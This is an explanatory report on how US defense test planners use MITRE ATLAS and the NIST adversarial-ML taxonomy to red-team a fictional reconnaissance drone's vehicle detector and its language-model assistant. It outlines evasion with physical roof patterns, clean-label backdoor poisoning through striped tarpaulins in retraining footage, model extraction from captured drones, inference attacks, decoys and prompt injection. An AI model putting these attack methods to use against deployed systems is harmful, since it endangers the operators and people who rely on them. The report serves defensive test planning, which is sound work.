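# Attack catalogs in planning adversarial tests of defense AI

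## What is tested, and the main kinds of attack on machine learning

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Developers choose a general mathematical form, called a model, and adjust its numerical parameters on a large set of examples until it gives the right output for most of them. A model that finds vehicles in aerial photographs, for instance, gets its parameters from thousands of photographs in which people have marked the vehicles. Armed forces use such models to identify targets and sort surveillance footage, so an enemy has reason to make them fail. Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning models and of defenses against them.

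Attack catalogs are structured public lists of attack methods. The main ones in defense work are ATLAS, run by the US nonprofit research organization MITRE, and a taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards laboratory. Test planners in the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) consult these catalogs when deciding what a red team should try. A red team is a group of testers who act as the adversary to find how a system can fail.

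### A hypothetical drone

The running example is a small, fictional reconnaissance drone, not based on any real program. Its camera feeds a vehicle detector, a model that draws a box around each vehicle and labels it ("truck", "tank") with a confidence score. The detector runs on an onboard computer, and a contractor retrains it once a month on footage the drones have brought back. On the ground, a language-model assistant, the kind of software behind chatbots, turns the detections into a short written summary. An intelligence analyst reads the summary and decides what to pass on.

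The individual pieces have real counterparts. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 military AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically and process surveillance. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment. According to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through a platform called Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of one campaign. The regular retraining is also plausible. *Test and Evaluation of Systems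 with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) gives a vehicle recognizer as an example of a model that developers may have to adapt over time, because new vehicles appear and old ones change.

### Where an attacker can reach the system

An attacker has opportunities from long before the drone takes off until after it lands. The table covers the invented system from the first footage to the monthly update.

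| Part | In the drone system | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Drones record footage over contested ground | Stage what the drones see, or alter stored images |
| Labeling | Annotators mark and name each vehicle | Deceive or recruit an annotator |
| Training | The contractor fits the detector, using open-source code libraries | Tamper with the training code or a library |
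| Model file | The contractor saves the detector as a file, with settings such as the confidence threshold | Swap the file, edit part of it, or change the threshold |
| Sensor | The camera records the scene below | Paint, cover or light a vehicle; dazzle the lens |
| Deployed device | The onboard computer runs the detector | Recover a crashed drone and copy its contents |
| Operator | The analyst relies on the assistant's summary | Set out decoys until the analyst stops trusting the summaries |
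| Update path | Every drone receives a new model file each month | Replace the file on its way to the drone |

Some of these openings can be exploited without any knowledge of machine learning. Smith and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories point out that many systems store a finished model and load it when needed, so an intruder can subvert such a system by replacing the file or altering part of it. An intruder can also change the thresholds that determine when the system acts or retrains, which often sit in an ordinary configuration file. These attacks require access to the computers, whereas anyone on the ground below the camera can change what it records.

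*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of the NIST taxonomy, sorts attackers by what they control: the training data, its labels, the source code, the model, or the inputs to the deployed model. Some attackers control none of these and can only submit queries. Because the drone is retrained monthly, an enemy who controls one of its inputs can also gain a little control over its training. A truck parked under the flight path becomes an input to the detector and, a few weeks later, part of the training data, without the enemy entering any network. Vassilev and colleagues list civilian precedents, including poisoning incidents against Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. In each case, the attackers submitted bad samples after release, counting on continuous updates to carry them into the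 model.

### Four families of attack

Evasion means causing a deployed model to give a wrong output by altering its input, without changing the model itself. In the laboratory, researchers usually compute a small change to an image, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes the model assign the image to a different class. They call the altered image an adversarial example. In the field, the alteration has to be physical and work from different distances and angles. A truck crew might fix a printed pattern to the roof so that a drone's detector misses the truck, though a person watching the same footage would see it.

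Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the training data, or the model before deployment, so that the resulting model misbehaves. Some poisoning degrades the model's overall performance, which its owners are likely to notice in routine accuracy figures, while some affects only a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, who must be able to influence both the training data and the model's later inputs. In the drone example, suppose the enemy gives farmers orange-striped tarpaulins, and their trucks pass under the drones for two months. The annotators correctly label the trucks as civilian. If the retrained detector comes to associate the stripes with civilian traffic, the enemy can cover a missile carrier with the same tarpaulin and drive it past. Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks "clean-label"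 because the attacker has no control over the labels, and they note that these attacks typically need more poisoned samples than those in which the attacker also falsifies the labels. A red team could test whether a few dozen tarpaulins would be enough.

Model extraction means obtaining a model's parameters, or a working copy of its behavior, without permission. Vassilev and colleagues describe it mainly for cloud services, where the attacker sends many queries and reconstructs the model from the answers. An enemy unit that recovers a crashed drone may instead be able to read the model file from the onboard computer. Attackers often use an extracted model to prepare another attack. With a copy of the detector, for example, enemy engineers can keep testing roof patterns until one evades detection.

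In an inference attack, the attacker learns facts about the training data from the model or its outputs. Membership inference tests whether one record was in the training set, typically by checking whether the model fits that record more closely than records it was not trained on. In property inference, the attacker learns about the training set as a whole. An enemy with a copy of the detector might estimate what share of its training images showed snow-covered ground, and infer where the drone's owners expect to fight.

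### What the attacker knows

The difficulty of all these attacks depends on how much the attacker knows about the model, and the field distinguishes three levels of access. White-box access is full knowledge of the model's internals, which Vassilev and colleagues take to include the training data, the architecture (the arrangement of the model's layers) and the settings used in training. Few real enemies know that much, but testers assume it to measure the worst case. They may also assume that the attacker knows the defenses and can mount an adaptive attack, which is designed against the particular defense in place. With black-box access, the attacker knows nothing or almost nothing about the internals and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box access is anything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters.

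Battlefield cases fit these terms imperfectly. An enemy who has captured the drone has the parameters but not the training footage, which counts as gray-box access. But the architecture and parameters are what matter for designing an evasion attack, so this enemy is about as well placed as a white-box attacker. An enemy who has only watched the drone pass overhead is worse placed than the black-box attacker in most research, who can see the model's outputs. That enemy's best option is probably to train a substitute detector on similar images, design the attack against it, and hope that the attack transfers to the real one. Researchers have documented such transfer many times. A test plan that says only "black-box" therefore doesn't fully specify which enemy the red team should imitate.

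### Defense testing and the red team

The Department of Defense tests its systems in three main ways. Developmental testing accompanies design and engineering. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) groups the purposes of this testing under four headings: characterizing performance, characterizing risk, informing systems engineering and informing acquisition management. Operational testing examines whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic use by its intended operators, and the department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets specific rules for AI. Live-fire testing examines what happens when weapons hit the system, or when the system's own weapons hit a target. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, its primary emphasis is vulnerability with respect to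 user casualties, with equal consideration for susceptibility to attack and combat performance. The drone carries no crew or weapons, so attacks on its detector would come up mostly in developmental and operational testing.

Standard test methods are poorly suited to finding such attacks. Testers of conventional systems often use design of experiments, a statistical method in which they test a limited number of conditions and interpolate between the results. This works when performance changes smoothly, or when testers can predict where it will change abruptly, as they can from physics for an aircraft near the speed of sound. No comparable theory exists for most machine-learning models, in which a very small change in input can produce a very different output. The Department of Defense guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Design of experiments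 may work for the average. For the worst case, the guidebook calls for red-teaming in sequence, using each result to choose the next attempt, to find failures "lurking between the design points of a traditional test plan".

Smith and colleagues describe how a red team would test a system with a machine-learning component. The team first agrees on the goal, the rules of engagement and the threat model, which is a description of the attacker it will imitate. It gathers documents and interviews the developers, then traces where data enters and leaves the model. It uses these access points to identify weaknesses, then plans and carries out attacks. In the last stage of analysis, the team considers how the results affect the mission. Missing one truck in a convoy of twenty may matter very little to the analyst, but missing the only missile carrier matters a lot. Smith and colleagues want the team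 to be independent of the developers, so that its members can report bad news without fearing for their careers or working relationships. They also want the team to include experts in machine learning and in adversarial machine learning.

### Why planners want a list

Such experts are scarce. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its guidebook that many programs lack enough time, money or personnel to test AI systems under the larger range of conditions they require. A model may also need retesting if it changes after fielding, which for the drone could be every month. KJZZ reported that another office in the department, which helps teach its responsible-AI guidelines, had authority to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the positions by February 2026. That office does not run red teams, but it draws on a similar pool of expertise.

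A tester trained in network security or aircraft instrumentation cannot be expected to follow the research literature. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning since 2021 on a single preprint server, as of July 2024. A catalog reduces this to a list that a planner can go through in a few days, striking out what does not apply. It also helps with automation, because someone has to write down attack patterns before a system can run them. Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* that in March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, was looking for a test system that could run adversarial prompts and attack patterns automatically.

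The other benefit is a common vocabulary, which the field does not yet have. Smith and colleagues group model extraction and membership inference under "stealing". Vassilev and colleagues classify both as privacy attacks, although they acknowledge that the traditional cybersecurity term is confidentiality. In the Department of Defense guidebook, "extraction" means querying a system to reverse-engineer sensitive information, which could also cover an inference attack. A contractor who promises to test for extraction and a program office that asks for it may therefore have different tests in mind. Shared catalog entries would help them notice the difference before the contract is signed.

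It is still unclear whether planning from a catalog finds the attacks that matter. A red team without a list may spend its weeks on printed roof patterns, because its members know them best, and never look at the monthly retraining. With a catalog, the team would at least have poisoning on its agenda. But the catalog would not list tarpaulins on farm trucks, an idea that has to come from someone who knows the local traffic and how the annotators work. The guidebook's point about failures between test conditions probably applies to attacks too. A detector that withstands every cataloged method may still fail against an uncataloged variation.

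## How the attack catalogs are built and what they leave out

MITRE modeled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalog of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. Most professional network defenders already know ATT&CK, so they can navigate ATLAS quickly. The resemblance helps drone testers less, because ATLAS has a whole column on stealing account names and passwords but only one entry on acquiring printed patterns, decoys and lasers. The NIST taxonomy grew out of research papers instead, and it has different gaps.

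### Tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies

The ATLAS website shows the catalog as a grid. Each column is a tactic, meaning an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as gathering information or getting into a network. Below each tactic are techniques for achieving that goal, some of which are divided into sub-techniques. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July release, contains sixteen tactics. All but AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging point to a counterpart in ATT&CK. AI Model Access covers every way of reaching a model, from full knowledge of its internals to presence in the physical environment where it collects data. The truck crew under the drone has this last kind of access. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a substitute model or crafting adversarial inputs.

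Some of the names can mislead newcomers. The Defense Evasion tactic covers evading AI-enabled security software, such as malware detectors. Hiding a truck from the drone's detector belongs elsewhere in the grid, under the technique Evade AI Model.

The entry closest to the truck crew's work is Physical Countermeasures, which MITRE created in March 2025 as a sub-technique of Acquire Infrastructure. Most of the other sub-techniques concern computing resources, such as web domains and cloud services. MITRE's description mentions patterns on stickers or T-shirts, disguises and decoys as ways to disrupt the model, and laser pointers and light bulbs as ways to disrupt the sensor. It gives no distances, materials or success rates. The rest of the entry consists of an ID, dates, a rating of the evidence and the platform label "Enterprise". Other entries are labeled Predictive AI (models that classify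 or estimate), Generative AI (models that produce text or images) or Agentic AI (models that take actions). The drone's detector is predictive AI, so a planner who filtered the file for that label would miss Physical Countermeasures.

ATLAS also lists mitigations, which MITRE (2023) describes as security concepts and classes of technology that can keep an attack from succeeding. A red team can use this list to anticipate the defenses it may meet and prepare adaptive attacks against them.

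Case studies show the order of steps in an attack, which single entries do not. One covers a red team exercise against a Microsoft Azure cloud service, and its ATLAS record is republished on the site Prompt Risk DB. In the later steps, the team used the target model and its data to craft adversarial inputs offline, reached the model through an exposed interface, checked that the inputs worked on the production system, and then replayed them in a live attack. The record lists these steps under AI Attack Staging, AI Model Access, AI Attack Staging again, and Impact. An enemy who only watches the drone from below could not test inputs on the production system, so a red team that copied the sequence unchanged would imitate a better-informed attacker than the one it expects.

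### From submission to publication

MITRE accepts proposals from outside contributors, and the security company Trend Micro has described one of its own. A contributor writes up an attack as a series of steps and matches each step to a technique. According to MITRE's notes on its data repository, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, the ATLAS website then checks the uploaded file against a schema, a formal specification of the fields a case study must contain. The check catches missing or malformed fields, but people have to judge whether the attack happened as described.

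After MITRE accepts a case study, its scripts build the public data file from the source records, and the website uses the same data. Trend Micro's study became AML.CS0028. The company called it the first ATLAS study of an attack path through cloud systems and containers (packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run). It also claimed that MITRE had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020. Trend Micro had an interest in making acceptance sound rare, and a shortage of submissions may explain the low figure as much as strict review does.

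Since October 2021, each technique page has displayed examples taken from the steps of case studies, according to a MITRE release note (2021). A planner therefore has much more to work with when a technique appears in many case studies than when it appears in none.

### Growth since 2021

Microsoft helped MITRE build the first version of ATLAS, the 2020 Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website the following June. Fourteen of the sixteen tactics at launch came directly from ATT&CK.

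| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | about 69 | 57 |

The September 2025 row comes from MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The May 2026 counts of tactics and techniques come from a capture of the official data file from MITRE (2026). The 57 case studies and the total of about 170 techniques and sub-techniques come from *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the training company CyberDefenders. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, says the same catalog has "170 techniques". A contractor could therefore quote either 101 or 170 for the same release, so anyone who cites a count should state the release and whether the count includes sub-techniques.

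The catalog grew by 36 techniques in its first four years and by 35 in the next eight months. It grew fastest in the autumn of 2025. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives a count of 84 techniques for the November release, 18 more than in September. Language models and the agents built on them account for much of this growth. All fifteen new techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE announced in September concern these systems or the services attached to them, and none of their titles mentions a camera or other sensor.

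The dates in the July 2026 file suggest that MITRE rebuilt the list of tactics, even though their number looks almost constant. Twelve of the present tactics date from 2021 and January 2022. Privilege Escalation and Credential Access followed in October 2023, Command and Control in April 2024, and Lateral Movement in October 2025. All four are ordinary network-intrusion tactics with counterparts in ATT&CK. MITRE seems to have removed the conventional stages after the launch to focus the catalog on machine learning, then gradually restored them. The restored tactics are useful for planning tests of the drone's ground station, which is an ordinary computer network, but add little for tests of the aircraft's camera.

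### Feasible, Demonstrated, Realized

Since September 2025, MITRE has given each technique one of three maturity levels, based on the evidence behind it. Feasible means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated means it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system. Realized means a threat actor has used it against an AI-enabled system in a real incident. The levels do not indicate how difficult or harmful a technique is.

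MITRE rates 5 of the first 30 technique and sub-technique entries in the July 2026 file as Feasible, 16 as Demonstrated and 9 as Realized. These entries mostly concern reconnaissance, acquiring resources and tampering with the supply chain, so the proportions may well differ for attacks on the model itself.

The ratings can be odd. Searching preprint servers for a target's research is rated Demonstrated, while searching journals and conference proceedings is rated only Feasible, even though any enemy intelligence service that can do one can do the other. Probably someone documented an exercise in which a red team searched a preprint server, and no one documented one in which a red team searched a journal. A planner who dropped every technique rated Feasible would then be excluding journal searches only because no one had documented them.

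Checking a rating also takes some work, because 28 of those thirty entries have an empty reference list. One of the 28 is Physical Countermeasures, which MITRE rates as Demonstrated. To find out what was demonstrated, a planner has to find and read the case studies that use the entry. It matters a great deal to a drone program whether the demonstration used, for example, a sticker on a road sign or a pattern on a vehicle seen from the air, and the rating doesn't distinguish between them. Some planners may also be tempted to treat maturity as an estimate of likelihood, which the definitions do not support.

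### Who contributes, and what stays secret

Much of the recent growth came through Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024 for its member organizations. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thanked sixteen of them by name in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*.

| Kind of organization | Partners |
|---|---|
| Banks | Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank, Standard Chartered |
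| Security vendors | AttackIQ, CrowdStrike, Ensign InfoSecurity, Fortinet |
| Technology and IT services | Fujitsu, Microsoft, Sopra Steria |
| Other | Booz Allen Hamilton, HCA Healthcare, Siemens, Verizon Business |

Twelve of the sixteen are banks, security vendors or technology firms. Booz Allen Hamilton is a consultancy with a large US defense business, and several of the technology firms also sell to armed forces, so there is some military experience on the list. But the list includes no armed service and no company whose main business is weapons. Cunningham and Dotter credit the project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies, equal to roughly a quarter of the May 2026 total for techniques and sub-techniques and a third of the total for case studies.

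These partners contribute what they see in their own work. A bank's security staff deal with fraud models, chatbots and stolen credentials, and the project's tools reflect the same concerns. According to Cunningham and Dotter, the project's first attack-emulation scenarios involved prompt injection (instructions that an attacker slips into a language model's input) against organizations' chatbots. A red team testing the drone's language-model assistant might be able to adapt those scenarios, but the team testing the detector would have to write its own.

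The eleven early case studies on MITRE's *Case Studies Page*, from the catalog's first period, are also mostly about commercial software and online services such as spam filters, malware scanners and machine translation. Judging by their titles, none involves a military system. Two involve cameras, but both target facial recognition, which is a very different task from finding a truck at a slant angle through haze. One of the two is a demonstration by MITRE. The other, a camera hijack, appears to be the attack on a foreign tax authority's face-recognition system that MITRE later cited for its losses of more than $77 million.

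Secrecy probably has a larger effect than the membership list. A tax fraud of that size tends to end up in court files and newspapers. When a convoy gets past a drone, the drone's owners may never learn of it. If they do, they have good reason to classify it, and the convoy's commander has good reason to keep quiet so that the method can be used again. Red-team results on military systems are often secret too. MITRE runs federally funded research centers and may know of such cases, but it clears ATLAS releases for unlimited public distribution, so they can't include anything classified. A battlefield attack could therefore remain listed as Feasible for years after an army began using it.

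To make reporting easier, MITRE offers to take reports in protected or anonymized form, which might suit a defense contractor with an embarrassing incident to disclose. In March 2023 it also started an exploratory team with NATO on threats to AI-enabled systems. The catalog could accommodate what these channels might bring in. MITRE's description of the Initial Access tactic, for example, includes edge devices such as sensor platforms as possible targets.

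The tilt is easiest to see in the level of detail. ATLAS has separate sub-techniques for reading a target's journal articles, preprints and blog posts, all of which one analyst could finish in an afternoon, but it groups printed patterns, disguises, decoys, lasers and lamps into a single sub-technique, even though each needs its own specialists, equipment and days on a test range. Many of the descriptions also assume that the victim is a company. In one technique, the attacker searches Google Play and other app stores for software with AI components, but that search will not find the detector on a reconnaissance drone.

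Two other public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), depend on public disclosure as much as ATLAS does, so they do not fill the gap. The AI Incident Database gathers reports of harm involving AI systems, largely from the press, and many of these describe accidents with no attacker. AVID records weaknesses in particular models and datasets. Both can give a tester ideas about how detectors fail.

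### Whether entries should require evidence

There are good reasons for MITRE to ask for evidence of an attack instead of including any that a knowledgeable person considers plausible. Test time is short, and a program manager who has to pay for a week on a range will want to know that the attack has worked somewhere. A red team can reconstruct a documented attack step by step, and software can repeat it if the documentation is detailed enough. By 2023 MITRE had released Arsenal, a plugin that adds ATLAS techniques to CALDERA, its tool for imitating intruders automatically. An entry based on evidence is also open to correction, because a skeptic can examine the case study and argue that the target was unrealistic.

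The required evidence also doesn't have to come from a real incident. A technique qualifies as Feasible if it has worked in a research setting, so a university group's success in fooling an aerial vehicle detector could be the basis for an entry. The requirement leaves out only attacks with no public trace.

Attacks that have not been publicly documented may be the most important ones for a military planner. A capable enemy chooses methods partly because the other side has not seen them, so the lack of a published precedent is no reassurance. Attacks also take time to enter a catalog. MITRE has shortened this delay by moving to monthly releases and, according to Cunningham and Dotter, by producing its first rapid-response report on an emerging incident, but these measures only help with attacks that become public. On balance, requiring evidence seems right for a shared catalog, which would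 otherwise fill with speculation that nobody could rank or reproduce. But a defense program then needs a second list of its own, drawn from intelligence reports, classified test results and the guesses of people who know the operating environment, and it should not hold that list to the same standard of proof.

### The NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues compiled the NIST taxonomy from an extensive literature review, conversations with experts and their own research. They come from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the US and UK government institutes for AI safety and security. They mainly aim to standardize terminology, and they organize attacks by properties of the attacker and the target instead of by the stages of an intrusion.

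The catalogs classify attacks by five properties: the type of AI system (predictive or generative), the stage of the model's life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities, and knowledge. The goals for predictive systems are the standard ones in computer security. In an availability breakdown, the attacker keeps other people from getting timely and reliable service from the system. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system produce the outputs the attacker wants. In a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains restricted information about the model or its training data. For generative systems, the catalogs add misuse, in which someone gets around developers' limits on harmful uses.

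The orange-striped tarpaulins show how the scheme works. The detector is a predictive system, and the enemy acts both during training and after deployment, aiming for an integrity violation. The enemy can influence the training data and the deployed model's inputs, but not the labels. Knowledge of the model's internals would help but isn't essential. These properties lead to one entry in the index, Clean-label Backdoor (NISTAML.021). By working through them, the planner learns what the enemy must be able to control for each entry, and can rule out entries that require control the enemy doesn't have.

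The index for predictive systems has only fifteen IDs, some of which differ in a single property. Evasion and Black-box Evasion differ in what the attacker knows, and Model Poisoning has three IDs, depending on whether it harms availability, harms integrity or enters through a supplier. The broad entries make the taxonomy easy to survey but leave most practical questions open. Vassilev and colleagues count radar, infrared, lidar and hyperspectral pictures as images, and their scheme does not depend on the kind of data. Evasion therefore covers both a printed sticker and a heated panel that confuses a thermal camera, and the index does not show whether anyone has made such a panel work.

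A catalog drawn from the literature is also selective, because researchers study what they have access to. Vassilev and colleagues set out to cover the most widely studied and currently effective attacks. Ordinary images are convenient to study because a computer can adjust pixel values smoothly and calculate which adjustments will change the model's answer. Few academics study attacks that require an aircraft, a military sensor and a closed range, probably too few for these attacks to be among the most widely studied. NIST published the current edition of Vassilev and colleagues' catalog in March 2025 and says only that it intends to update it, while MITRE now revises ATLAS every month.

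Vassilev and colleagues also exclude attacks that resemble traditional cyberattacks, including those on the platform that runs a model, and leave them to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. They do not recommend how much risk an organization should accept, since that depends on the application.

### The same attacks in both catalogs

A program that uses both catalogs needs a crosswalk, a table that matches entries in one to entries in the other. The crosswalk below covers several attacks on the drone system. The matches are approximate because an ATLAS entry often describes one step of an attack where a NIST entry describes the whole attack.

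| Attack on the drone system | NIST entry | Closest ATLAS entries |
|---|---|---|
| A roof pattern hides a truck | Evasion | Physical Countermeasures, Craft Adversarial Data, Evade AI Model |
| The enemy perfects the pattern on a substitute detector | Black-box Evasion | Create Proxy AI Model |
| Striped tarpaulins get into the training footage | Clean-label Backdoor | Poison Training Data |
| An intruder alters the model file | Model Poisoning | Manipulate AI Model |
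| The enemy estimates how much training footage shows snow | Property Inference | Exfiltration via AI Inference API |
| Special inputs slow the onboard computer | Energy-latency | Denial of AI Service |
| Decoys bury the analyst in false detections | None | Spamming AI System with Chaff Data |

The roof pattern has one entry in the NIST index but is split across at least three in ATLAS, so a planner using ATLAS has to assemble the attack from its parts. ATLAS is more helpful on what the enemy would have to do beforehand, and it covers the decoys, which work by wearing out the analyst and need not fool the model in any subtle way. The NIST index is more precise about attacks on training data. It separates property inference, membership inference and data reconstruction, whereas a planner who started from the broad ATLAS entry might test one of these and forget the others.

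Some attacks fit poorly in both catalogs. One is attribute inference, in which the attacker learns a sensitive attribute of a training record, such as where a particular photograph was taken. Vassilev and colleagues name it in their discussion of privacy attacks but give it no ID in their index, so a team that planned from the index alone would miss it. Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain memory cells so rapidly that bits flip in the cells next to them, is harder to place. It can corrupt a model's parameters while the computer is running. It attacks the platform, so it falls outside NIST's scope. The hardware sub-technique in ATLAS, which MITRE rates as Feasible, covers tampering with the hardware supply chain, but Rowhammer needs no tampering before delivery.

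Captured drones cause the same kind of difficulty. The NIST scheme places model extraction under query access, and MITRE describes exfiltration as stealing data "from your network". Neither description fits soldiers who read the model off a crashed drone, since they send no queries and enter no network.

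## From catalog to test plan

US defense planners must meet policy requirements before they turn to a catalog. The Department of Defense's main rules for testing AI are in Manual 5000.101, which took effect in December 2024. The manual requires live-fire testing to include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". It does not mention ATLAS or the NIST taxonomy, even in its reference list, so planners must choose the specific attacks that cover these five terms themselves.

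### What the rules require

The five terms have nothing to do with munitions, but they fall under live-fire testing because the department has extended it to what it calls "full spectrum" survivability. For AI systems, that includes surviving cyberattacks.

The drone carries no crew or weapons, so its program may not have to do live-fire testing and would then follow only the rules for operational testing. Those rules require the test plan to account for malicious data poisoning, and they list robustness against adversarial inputs as one example of what testers should measure. They don't mention extraction, so the program could probably comply without asking what an enemy would learn from a crashed drone.

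The manual's glossary defines extraction as retrieving information or features from data with AI techniques, which is ordinary data processing, not an attack. Its definition of interrogation covers any questioning of an AI system, and its definition of evasion is broad enough to include poisoning. It doesn't define "counter-AI techniques" at all. A contractor who took the glossary literally could test for extraction without attacking anything. The program office can prevent this by writing catalog entries into the contract, such as NIST's entry for model extraction, instead of the single word "extraction."

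The manual is still in force. In July 2026 the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* listed it with its original date and no amendments. It therefore still excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and reward), which the department intends to add when test procedures for them mature. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), the Government Accountability Office found that the office responsible for the manual had gone from 126 staff to 30 and no longer oversaw 90 programs. The manual still applies to those programs, but they no longer need the office to review and approve their test plans.

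Three other documents matter here. The department's AI guidebook of February 2025 gives advice on red-teaming. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends adversarial testing among other methods but gives it only about two of its roughly 180 pages. The newest, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), is a binding manual on cyber testing. The table shows how all four documents apply to the drone system.

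| Document | Force | The drone's detector | The language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual 5000.101 | Binding | Covered | Excluded as generative AI |
| AI guidebook | Advice | Covered | Left to a later release |
| Autonomous systems guidebook | Advice | Covered if the drone acts on its own | Excluded as a decision aid |
| Cyber test manual | Binding | Covered | Covered |

Only the cyber manual, which applies to all the department's systems, covers the assistant. For AI, it lists poisoning of training data and model parameters, altered analytics, and model extraction as attacks for planners to consider. It omits evasion, perhaps because an enemy can evade a model with a pattern on a truck roof, without intruding into a computer. A program that left AI security entirely to its cyber testers might therefore miss the attack that is easiest for the enemy to carry out.

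More guidance comes from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which Manual 5000.101 makes responsible for issuing methods and best practices for testing AI. A section of the AI guidebook covers the office's test strategy frameworks. The office now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose staff publish both guidebooks, so the Department of Defense's advice on developmental testing may become more uniform.

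### Where a catalog can enter the plan

The cyber manual's reference list includes neither ATLAS nor ATT&CK, but one of the manual's rules allows for both. The Department of War requires test plans to incorporate all relevant tactics, techniques and procedures that threat actors use, drawing on open-source, commercial and government intelligence. ATLAS is an open source, and it uses "tactic" and "technique" in much the same sense as the manual. In the manual, a "procedure" is a more detailed account of how someone carries out a technique. For the ATLAS entry Physical Countermeasures, for example, a procedure would specify the size of the printed pattern, the ink, and where on the roof the crew should attach the pattern. The catalogs mostly don't give this much detail, so the red team has to work out the procedures.

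Read strictly, the rule covers only techniques that real attackers have used. ATLAS rates these techniques Realized, but it rates Physical Countermeasures only Demonstrated. A planner who wants to test roof patterns can cite a second requirement, that the test account for the enemy's most dangerous courses of action as well as the most likely ones.

### From the mission to the attacker

The cyber manual also sets out a planning procedure, which, with some changes, works for attacks on models. A working group does the planning and includes AI specialists where the system calls for them. The program manager must set up the group at the start of the program or before the first request for proposals. The early start matters for the drone because the contract determines whether testers will see the training data.

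The group first describes the system and its mission, which for the drone might be to report a missile carrier to the analyst while there is still time to act. The group then breaks the mission into functions and identifies those whose failure would defeat it. These include detecting the carrier and passing the detection through the assistant to the analyst, since a detection is useless if the assistant's summary omits it.

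Next, the group lists what the enemy might want to damage or steal and how it could reach those targets. The assets include the model file, the footage, and the analyst's trust in the summaries. The report's first table lists some entry points, but the Department of War also has planners examine the electromagnetic spectrum, which would add the drone's radio link. Additions like this are a good reason to survey the equipment before opening a catalog, because a planner who starts from attack methods tends to look only for the places where those methods apply.

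The group then describes the attackers, including what each one wants, knows and can reach. For the drone, three would probably be enough:

- A truck crew wants to pass unseen. It can change what the camera records but never sees the detector's output.
- A technical intelligence unit has recovered a crashed drone and wants to help many truck crews. It has the model's parameters but not the training footage.
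- An intruder in the contractor's network wants to disable the whole fleet. It can alter the training data and the monthly update.

The truck crew is the most likely of these, and the intruder is probably the most dangerous. Intelligence staff may know better, and the working group has to ask for their support. The Department of War, in its advice on connections with other agencies, notes that commercial threat information can prompt work with the intelligence community. ATLAS could do the same, since many of its contributors are companies. A planner who finds a technique there can ask whether a particular army has the printers, engineers or network access to use it.

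### Selecting and rejecting techniques

Once the attackers are defined, the team can go through the catalog entry by entry. It keeps a technique if at least one of the three attackers could use it and success would harm the mission. It doesn't drop a technique for being hard to test, because testers can use a white card, which lets them skip a step, such as breaking into a network, and start with whatever that step would have given them.

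The table shows how a team might decide on eleven techniques for the drone system. All but one are ATLAS entries.

| Technique | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Countermeasures | Test | Anyone below the drone can use them, and they could hide the vehicles it is looking for |
| Create Proxy AI Model | Test | The truck crew's side cannot see the detector's output, so its engineers need a substitute to design patterns |
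| Poison Training Data | Test | The contractor retrains on footage of scenes the enemy can stage |
| Manipulate AI Model | Test with a white card | One altered update would reach every drone; the team starts with access to the update server |
| Spamming AI System with Chaff Data | Test | Decoys are cheap, and the test has to include the analyst |
| Reading the model off a captured drone | Test | The team adds this one itself, since neither catalog describes it well |
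| Search for the target's published research | Do at a desk | The team needs to know what the contractor has already revealed |
| Denial of AI Service | Bench test first | The team times the detector on crowded images and plans flights only if it slows down |
| LLM Prompt Injection | Defer | The assistant receives labels and scores; the team must first check whether the enemy can get any text into it |
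| Exfiltration via AI Inference API | Reject as written | The enemy has no online interface to query; the team tries inference attacks on the captured copy |
| Search app stores for the target's software | Reject | The detector is not for sale in one |

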